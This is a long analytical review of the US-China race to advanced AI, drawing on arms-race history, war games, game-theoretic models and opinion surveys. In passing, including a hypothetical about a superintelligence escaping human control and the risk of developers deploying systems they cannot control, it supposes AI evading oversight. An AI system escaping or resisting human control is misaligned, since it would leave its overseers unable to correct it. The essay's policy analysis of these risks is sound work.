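Aschenbrenner's views about speed also fit awkwardly with his advice. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If so, a country that spends those months on testing risks giving up the advantage it raced for. He could answer that America should spend only the time it can spare. But officials would have to work out how much that was during an intelligence explosion, while both countries' systems were changing quickly.

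The leader must also prevent theft. Brundage cites RAND research that found frontier companies were years away from being able to defend against the most capable state attackers. OpenAI reportedly suffered a breach in 2023, and a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024. If a rival can copy a model, a pause gives it time to do so. Rendall and colleagues cite *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for the similar argument that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

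Finally, the leader has to want to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. This is a little harsh, since the 2025 Action Plan did propose research on controlling AI systems. But Aschenbrenner's argument requires slowing down, and nothing in the plan would slow a frontier developer.

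A larger lead would help with some of these problems, but it could also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival has reason to attack if it sees itself losing a decisive contest. It has less reason to attack if it thinks it can still win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. A larger lead may therefore be more dangerous to hold, at least if both sides believe that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. If they expect a smaller advantage, a six-month lead is unlikely to start a war and could leave time for a good deal of testing.

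### Bargaining from strength

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a more diplomatic version in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped it could turn this into a lasting advantage. He called the optimistic outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Aschenbrenner proposed that America offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

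Neither man was certain that the democracies would win. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who hold this view usually take China seriously as a contender and see racing as the way to improve the democracies' odds. That makes the argument harder to criticize as overconfident, but it also means the plan carries a real chance of losing.

The bargain also depends on China waiting to act until it has lost. If Chinese leaders expected America to gain a decisive advantage, they would be best able to bargain, or to disrupt the American project, before that happened. Katzke and Futerman argue that talk of an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security. The Soviet Union collapsed that year, which means something very different to a Communist government than to an American audience.

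Beijing would also have to believe Washington's promise not to interfere, though little would stop a country with overwhelming power from breaking it. Even a successful project could damage the liberal democracy that the coalition meant to defend. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system able to overpower foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it enormous power at home and make a coup much easier. A race would make this worse, because the government would develop the system quickly and in secret.

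Bargaining from a more modest position of strength is more plausible. Brundage suggests giving companies and countries access to advanced chips only if they meet safety standards that outside auditors can check. Those that complied would get chips immediately, and those that cheated could lose future supplies. No country would have to win the race first. But the offer is attractive only while China needs American chips, and it would be difficult to make while Washington was restricting those same chips to keep China as far behind as possible.

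### Could going faster reduce uncertainty?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes a different argument for speed in her chapter of the RAND collection. She thinks the main danger is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are, and so assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. A shorter period of ambiguity would leave less time for such mistakes.

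She also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade and to predict how a rival would interpret a military move. If several countries used systems that made similar predictions, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

Much of this depends on Kreps's stated assumption that the major governments and companies can observe each other's progress. They would publish test results and disclose enough about their models and compute for others to track them, without having to reveal how the models worked. She admits that this creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a country that discloses its progress may lose out to one that keeps it secret. A race makes secrecy more tempting. The benefits she describes come largely from transparency, so a slower process with the same transparency might have most of them.

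Her argument also depends on her expectation that full AGI would take another 15 to 30 years, long enough for a dangerous interim. Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, that interim will be short even without extra effort, and racing would mainly leave less time to prepare for what follows.

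More knowledge of rivals' capabilities generally increased the danger of accidents in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This need not contradict Kreps, who is concerned with wars. A published test score could reassure a general that no surprise weapon is coming and also lead a company to skip a month of testing because its rival is close. To reduce both risks, governments would need to disclose safety practices as well as capabilities, so that each side could see that the other was not cutting corners to get ahead.

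### From talk of a race to a real one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was seriously racing. It could encourage us-against-them politics and crowd out the slow, inclusive discussion that a powerful technology needs. They thought a real race would add pressure to neglect safety and increase the risk of conflict, and a victory would concentrate power in the winner's hands.

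The distinction is useful because the rhetoric could be harmful even if China is not racing. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described how language could cause a race and did not measure how often it does. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold, but they also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and so has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. The rhetoric's effect presumably depends on whether the rival believes it and whether policy follows.

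For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these same assumptions make racing disastrous. If the technology is that powerful, rivals will consider using force to stop it. If it can defeat the world's strongest armies, losing control of it would be catastrophic. And for its owner to gain such a lead, the technology must improve extremely fast, which leaves very little time to develop methods of control.

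A decisive advantage makes both sides of RAND's inequality larger. Advocates of racing tend to notice the bigger prize, while Katzke and Futerman also count the bigger shared cost. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which both would choose restraint if each were confident that the other would too. This conclusion does not apply to a government that is almost certain it could control superintelligence. Such a government would see a large prize and a small cost, so it would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

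A hypothetical example shows how a reasonable government might take a terrible risk. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its superintelligence will escape human control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America holds back. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. Going ahead then looks safer. But the 20 per cent is an estimate of Chinese behaviour, which depends partly on what China expects America to do. If a believable American promise of restraint reduced it to 5 per cent, holding back would be safer. Officials who treat the estimate as fixed will not find out whether such a promise could lower it.

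The argument also doesn't oppose competition in general. Katzke and Futerman say the United States could pursue a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. Their reasoning therefore doesn't apply to most of the 2025 Action Plan, and applies much better to the proposal for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

Whether restraint is practical depends on verification, and experts disagree about how feasible that is. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the economy, two conditions that have helped arms control succeed. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, describe AI as being in an arms control "dead zone", because military and civilian systems are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would have to see each country's economic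 and military secrets. The industry in late 2026 looks more like the second description, since companies sell their most capable general-purpose models to ordinary customers.

Brundage thinks tracking hardware might help. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres use a lot of electricity, so governments can reasonably estimate how much compute a rival has. Inspectors could then ask a country to account for most of its compute and try to reduce the amount left unexplained. But they would find it hard to tell what any given chip was doing, and a country can rent chips located in another country.

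### What a race does to safety and the risk of war

In an earlier paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made several of the arguments that they later developed with Matthew Rendall, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. They argued that a race would leave less time to solve the alignment problem, draw money and researchers away from it, and encourage secrecy, which would make informed public debate harder.

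Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may determine the result. If ten laboratories judge a system too dangerous to build and an eleventh disagrees, the system still gets built. More competitors mean more chances that one of them will misjudge the risk. This "unilateralist's curse" is a problem even if every laboratory means well, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would solve it only if the two governments could control everyone capable of building such a system. They concede that better algorithms may eventually let others build one with widely available hardware.

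Rendall and colleagues are less certain about war. A race would encourage armed forces to automate more decisions, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It would also be hard to judge who was ahead, because AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles. Two governments could each conclude that they would win a war, or one could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its computer systems. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack just to stop the other's AI programme, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. An attack would become more likely, they think, if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

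Their most practical proposal is for countries to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them. Similarly, neither the United States nor China gains if the other loses control of an AI system. Sharing would also signal that a country did not want a race. The comparison is imperfect because a method for making AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, while a permissive action link does not make a warhead more powerful. Governments would have to choose what to share, but they could do so without waiting for a treaty.

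### Threatened sabotage and nuclear deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to stabilise the rivalry. They argued that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. They reasoned that if every government knew this, none would try to race ahead, and they compared the situation to nuclear deterrence.

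Deterrence would work only if rivals noticed a bid for AI dominance in time, could stop it, and judged the danger serious enough to risk a war. Critics cited by Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage would work, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could do lasting damage to a large programme with many data centres. Nuclear deterrence also benefits from an obvious line that both sides want to avoid crossing. Ordinary AI development does not become a bid for dominance at an equally clear moment, so a government might strike too early because of a mistaken intelligence report, or wait too long.

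Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the collection, considers how a country could deter attacks on its AI projects. It can protect them well enough that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make the existing situation attractive enough that rivals do not want to attack. Mueller points out that retaliation is a weak threat when nobody can identify the saboteur. Hiding data centres makes them harder to attack, but it also makes it harder for rivals to see that the country is not making a bid for dominance. He adds that China might not want to stop the American project at all. It could let America reach AGI first, steal what it could, and try to use the results better.

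James Fearon, the theorist of costly signals, questions the fear behind both racing and sabotage. He argues in his chapter that AGI is very unlikely to cancel nuclear deterrence. To overcome deterrence with AGI, a country would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or build an almost perfect defence against them. A surprise attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, and get thousands of steps right in an operation it could not test beforehand. The defender could also add decoys, move weapons at random and keep its command systems off any network.

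A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a country could smuggle a bomb across a border or release one from an underwater drone near a port. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because it has a small nuclear arsenal. China would be much better protected than North Korea even if it lost the race to AGI.

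If he is right, coming second would be bad for a nuclear power but would not threaten its survival, so both countries should be less willing to take extreme risks to avoid it. In the two-player game with a prize of 2, raising the payoff for being cautious alone from 0 to 0.5 lowers the confidence a country needs in its rival from 50 to 33 per cent. Bargaining from overwhelming strength would also be less likely to work, because China could refuse demands that affected its vital interests.

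Fearon's argument has limits that he mostly acknowledges. He thinks AI could still bring large advantages in conventional war, and that doubts about nuclear forces could lead to costly and dangerous efforts to strengthen them. He expects the worst effects to come from small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, a danger that Washington and Beijing would both want to contain. He takes no position on whether humans might lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues say he seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to imagine, and they object that something hard to imagine may still be likely. They also argue that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to act in a crisis. Mueller similarly argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities.

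Race framing is one source of those beliefs. When a government keeps telling its public that the winner will take everything, its own officials and Beijing's find it harder to act on Fearon's more reassuring analysis.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a policy that does not depend on winning the race. Under it, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to come first or to limit the pace of progress. Many of these measures would be useful whether or not China is racing, and Washington could start on them without Beijing's agreement. They would do less to reduce the risk that a developer on either side loses control of its own system.

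## Earlier arms races and simulation games

In models of racing and caution, each government acts on what it believes about its rival. Real governments form those beliefs from poor intelligence. The United States twice hurried to build weapons because it overestimated a rival's programme, and later it failed to recognise the size of a secret Soviet programme. Simulation games let researchers watch people make similar judgements about AI. Both kinds of evidence are analogies, so their value depends on how closely earlier weapons resemble AI and how closely the players resemble real leaders.

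### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. That fear was the main motive for most of the scientists behind the American bomb programme, according to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

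Germany had physicists working on a bomb, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans, who were just starting their own crash programme, did not know this.

The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American economic output in 1944. It made nuclear weapons arrive sooner, and Belfield and Ruhl argue that it also sped up the Soviet bomb, because Soviet spies stole its secrets. Yet they think the scientists were "surely right" to push for the project in 1942, given what they knew. If Germany had been racing and America had not, the Nazis could have gained a monopoly on the bomb.

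The Manhattan Project became harder to defend once the fear of a German bomb proved false. In late 1944 an American intelligence team following Allied troops into Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around that time because its original purpose was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb on Japan three months after Germany surrendered. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission chose the project as its model for reaching AGI.

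### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellites. American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet missile testing had "an extremely high priority" and might be on a crash basis. CIA (1975), a history on the agency's website, traces the controversy that followed to a huge lack of information, which ended only in late 1961 with evidence from spies, intercepted communications and photographs.

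Until then, the agencies guessed. The table combines forecasts from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Soviet ICBMs expected | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 | 1960 |
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 | 1960 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 36 | End of 1960 |
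| 1960 | Air Force | 200 | Mid-1961 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 | Mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | Mid-1961 |

The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960. In September 1961 new intelligence led American analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Belfield and Ruhl repeat former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg's recollection that this estimate was exactly four. The document does not support him, though four does seem to have been the true number, as Day confirms in *Of myths and missiles*. The United States had about 40 ICBMs by then, about ten times as many.

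The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But self-interest doesn't fully explain the errors, because the CIA was badly wrong too. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made better ICBM estimates, apparently because they started from different assumptions. The American analysts were right that the Soviet Union could build ICBMs, but they had also assumed that it was steadily deploying its first type, as they acknowledged in a 1961 memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. That missile was enormous and slow to fuel, so Soviet leaders built few and preferred to wait for a better one.

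Politicians made the missile gap famous, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Day rejects the popular story that the government had withheld the intelligence from him. As a candidate, Kennedy had little to gain from dwelling on doubts about the gap.

Belfield and Ruhl blame the false alarm for a sprint that hastened the arrival of ICBMs, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The alarm explains the size of the American force less well, because the United States built most of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 Titan IIs it had by 1967 after September 1961, when officials already knew they were ahead. As with the atomic bomb, a mistaken belief helped to start a programme that continued without it. Evidence that China was not racing to AGI might have just as little effect on American AI spending.

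American analysts later made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet forces. In March 1963 they saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, well above the American total. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that Washington had underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap, and that people who remembered only the gap had created a myth of constant American exaggeration. He was right that the gap is a selective example. But the Soviet build-up may have been partly a response to the American one, in which case the false alarm of the 1950s helped to cause it.

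### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme and ordered its stocks destroyed. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons but has no inspection system.

The Soviet government then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines and came to employ tens of thousands of people. American officials grew suspicious, especially after anthrax from a military plant killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

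Soviet scientists also held a false belief. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had just hidden their work better. Nixon's decision was a costly signal by most standards, since he closed a working programme and destroyed its products. But the Soviet government could not rule out other laboratories, and people who wanted to continue their own research had a reason to assume they existed.

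This case is the best historical argument against relaxing too readily about a rival, because it shows that a government can sign a treaty, cheat on a huge scale and get away with it for nearly two decades. The American mistake did less harm than one might expect. The United States probably prepared too little for a biological attack, but it still had nuclear weapons to deter one, and no attack came. That fits James Fearon's argument that a nuclear power can survive coming second in another technology. Nixon also hardly needed the biological weapons he gave up, because his advisers saw little military use for them, but no American president is likely to think that about frontier AI.

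### The arms treaties of 1972

Six weeks after the biological convention was signed, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on nuclear arms. One limited each country to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each. The other froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Each side would use its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites.

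The Soviet government largely kept to these limits while secretly breaking the biological convention. It did build a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, but American intelligence found it in 1983, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The comparison suggests that a rival's commitment is much more reliable when someone can check it. It does not prove that satellites kept Moscow within the limits, since Moscow may have wanted biological weapons more than extra launchers.

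People who believe in bargaining from strength can point to the negotiations over missile defence. In 1967 President Johnson asked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit such defences, and Kosygin refused. In 1969 the Senate narrowly approved an American system, which President Nixon used as a bargaining chip, and in 1972 the Soviet Union accepted limits.

The history of missile launchers fits that argument less well. America's advantage was greatest in the early 1960s, and Soviet leaders responded by building missiles. They agreed to a freeze only after they had overtaken the United States in ICBM launchers. American strength gave Nixon something to trade, but a decisive lead did not persuade the Soviet Union to negotiate. That is a poor precedent for the plan to win the AI race first and negotiate with China afterwards.

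Reassurance also contributed. By limiting its defences, each country left itself open to retaliation, which made it easier to believe that neither was planning to strike first. In *Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control* (2022), former Pentagon officials Eric Edelman and Franklin Miller warn against expecting too much from this kind of restraint, arguing that when Washington put off modernising its nuclear forces, its rivals did not follow. Their objection is strong against a one-sided American pause in AI, but weaker against the bargain of 1972, in which each side got something in return.

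Even that bargain only redirected the competition, because its limits on launchers did not cover the number of warheads on each missile. By the mid-1970s American ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year to its own, according to *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (2008). An agreement that capped AI chips might similarly push developers to get more out of each chip. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in 2026 is closer to the 1963 hotline, since it would not limit anything.

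### How AI differs from missiles

Governments were the only customers for ICBMs, and without the Cold War nobody would have built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Private companies build frontier AI and sell it to millions of people, so a mistaken fear of China can explain less of the speed of AI development than the missile gap explains of the rush to build ICBMs. That fear may have more influence on regulation, export controls and military contracts, which officials control.

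A government also gives up more by halting a general-purpose AI model than by dismantling a missile, because it loses the model's commercial uses, such as in hospitals and banks, as well as its military ones. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that both Washington and Beijing have wrongly treated AI as a weapon that inspectors could count and cap. It describes the rivalry as an industrial competition over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. It also thinks China would gain most from a general slowdown because China is behind in models and hardware.

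The institute's description leaves more room for arms control than its conclusion suggests. Nobody can count talent very usefully, but chips and chip factories are physical objects. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* judges future nuclear limits by whether countries can monitor a capability well enough to restrain it with confidence. Miles Brundage's reasoning about tracking hardware suggests that large stocks of compute might pass that test, but their uses probably would not.

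AI capabilities are in some ways easier to assess than Soviet missiles were, because anyone can test a released model, while American analysts in 1958 had no Soviet ICBM to test. But a company can keep its best model private or tune a weaker one to do well on public tests. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warned that a country could fairly easily fake an advance and lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to copy something impossible.

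Estimates of countries' AI strength also go out of date quickly. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl answered warnings of an "AI gap" by pointing to American and allied dominance in chips, research and talent. The advantage in chips remains large, but by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. The missile gap therefore shows the danger of exaggerating what a rival has, but it is little help in predicting how long a real lead will last.

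### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games can at least put people in a situation that involves AI. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large AI developers. The teams choose policies and invest in research, and facilitators decide what happens as a result. The facilitators ran 43 games over four years.

Several patterns recurred when teams played the game. Races between the teams destabilised it, and avoiding a catastrophe usually depended on international cooperation. Teams often reached agreements but had trouble making them last. Governments and companies wanted different things. Cyber security mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of AI development.

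Those patterns agree with the formal models but don't independently confirm them, because the facilitators know the theory of AI races and help decide what each move leads to. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. A ban might have that effect, but the players learned what the moderator believed about China. The report of recurring patterns also relies on what facilitators remembered and found striking, which is weaker evidence than a count of how often each outcome occurred.

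### RAND's Two Moonshots and other games

RAND has run a larger series of games about crises on the way to AGI. Rich Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Girven says each session lasts two hours, which implies about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports 119 participants over ten runs of a scenario about AI and biological threats.

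The scenario closest to a US-China race is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) asked participants to advise the president after receiving intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed that it had already reached AGI and asked for government support.

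Participants wanted to know whether these technical claims were true. American analysts took four years to answer the same question about Soviet missiles. Many participants favoured investment, looser energy rules and giving AI companies access to sensitive government data. They disagreed most about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

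This is useful evidence that beliefs about the prize go together with a preference for racing, but it does not establish which comes first. A person who already distrusts China may find it easier to believe in a decisive prize. RAND also told every group that China had started a crash programme, so the game could not show whether players would have imagined a race on their own. Nobody played China, so an American team could propose an understanding with Beijing, but no opposing team could accept, refuse or cheat. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction, and the design suits that aim.

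CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games, run in 2023, in which a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategies players chose. This is some evidence against the idea that fear of a rival's AI drives people to escalate. But players in a military crisis have many other things to worry about, and small games can easily miss a modest effect. The games also predate the models that made AGI a serious subject in Washington, and they tested behaviour in a crisis, whereas a race consists mostly of decisions about budgets and rules over several years.

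In July 2026 CSIS ran a cyber exercise for members of two House committees, in which an AI agent played China. Using an agent removes the need to find a Chinese player, and an agent can repeat a game far more often than members of Congress can. But how it plays depends on its instructions and on what it learned about China in training. *Red Kraken*, CSIS's write-up of the exercise, treats a speech by Xi about leading a new global AI order as a declaration that China intended to dominate the United States in the AI race. An agent with instructions based on that reading would probably act in ways that seem to confirm it.

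*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that officials play a game about when and how the United States would intervene to keep Beijing from reaching AGI. The paper also finds that AGI is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and warns that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. A realistic game would therefore have to leave players unsure whether China was close to AGI, or even trying to build it. It would also need a China team that could see American preparations to intervene and decide whether to hurry.

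## Effects on American opinion and lawmaking

A survey experiment is less realistic than a simulation game, but it isolates the effect of a message better because researchers randomly assign who receives it.

### Testing messages about an arms race

*Artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports an experiment of this kind, which was part of a nationally representative survey of 2,000 American adults. Every respondent read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. One group read nothing else, while three other groups also read a short news article.

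| Article | Argument | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and AI should be used for everyone's good | Stephen Hawking |

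Respondents then rated two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the China chapter of a survey by the Center for the Governance of AI, found that respondents on average weakly agreed with both more military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so a person's view on military investment was almost no help in guessing their view on cooperation. The nationalist article that respondents read changed little. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent.

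The experiment measured what a further argument adds to the race frame, because even the people who read no article had just learned that an arms race was beginning. The results therefore don't rule out an effect of race framing itself on the public. To test that, the researchers would have had to give one group the same facts about investment without describing it as a race.

The Musk result is also hard to interpret because Hawking's article warned of the same catastrophic war without a clear effect. The difference may come from the speaker, the wording or chance. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* describes a design that deals with part of this problem. The researchers showed Americans real warnings about the security threat from China and randomised whether the warning came from Biden or Trump. They studied China in general, but the same method would work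 for AI.

Many Americans already thought China was strong in AI by the time of Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 survey, which asked each respondent to rate one of the two countries. Of those asked about China, 52 per cent called its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46 per cent of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. The American lead was much larger then than it is now. A politician who warned that China was catching up would have been repeating what many voters already believed.

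### Choosing between innovation and safety

Americans seem to prefer AI regulation that puts safety before innovation when nobody mentions China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. The researchers showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. The proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

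Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. This preference was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in policing or the workplace, although one might expect fear of a rival to matter most in warfare. The preference for safety was particularly strong in the United States, Britain and Germany. Americans also preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg concluded that the American approach to AI, which emphasizes innovation and the market, was the least consistent with what people wanted.

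None of the proposals came with a warning that a slower America might lose to China, so the survey can't show whether such a warning would have changed people's minds. It does suggest another reason policy might differ from public opinion. People with high incomes, a university education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Members of Congress and their staff mostly belong to that group, so they might favour innovation more than their voters do even if nobody described AI as a race.

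Warnings about AI do not always reduce support for it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about military uses of AI. As expected, people with more hawkish views on foreign policy were more supportive. So were people who thought AI was riskier, which the researchers had not expected. They suggested that some people see a dangerous technology as one their country needs to have.

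These correlations do not establish that fear of AI causes support for military AI. They are also consistent with the 2019 experiment, in which the Musk article warned about the race as well as the technology. A politician who tells voters only that AI is dangerous may persuade some of them that America should build it first.

### Abiri's argument about deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, thinks politicians and companies use the race to justify giving up safety rules. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts for the sake of argument that the United States is in a race, but argues that deregulation would help it only if a burst of speed produced a lasting lead, safety rules slowed developers significantly, and being first brought more security than hasty development took away.

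Abiri's strongest evidence is against the idea of a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare different models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though America had about ten times as much AI compute as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence partly to falling costs, open models and researchers moving between companies and countries.

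Later evidence mostly supports Abiri, since the best Chinese models were still only months behind in late 2026. But a short lead can also be an argument for deregulation, because it leaves little time for testing. He answers that America would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit. That is persuasive if a lead of a few months is worth little, but much less so if recursive self-improvement could make it permanent.

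His claim that regulation need not slow innovation is harder to assess. He points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry and credits them with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. The comparison shows that rules can encourage innovation, but not how much a particular AI law would slow it. A company could publish a safety plan in a few weeks, but waiting a year for a licence would be a serious delay.

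Abiri argues that deregulation would harm American security by leaving the country more exposed to disinformation and cyberattacks, making biological weapons easier to develop, and eventually encouraging companies to deploy systems they could not control. A hostile government or a terrorist group could exploit the first two weaknesses whether or not America won the race. This is probably his best answer to people who equate speed with national security.

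### From the hearing room to the states

In 2018, years before ChatGPT, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, opponents of regulation later used the race as a key argument against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability.

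*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that company witnesses at the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 connected loosely regulated development with American values and international rivalry, and that several senators then took up the theme. This is weak evidence that the witnesses persuaded them, because witnesses normally testify before senators question them, and committees often invite people whose views they already know.

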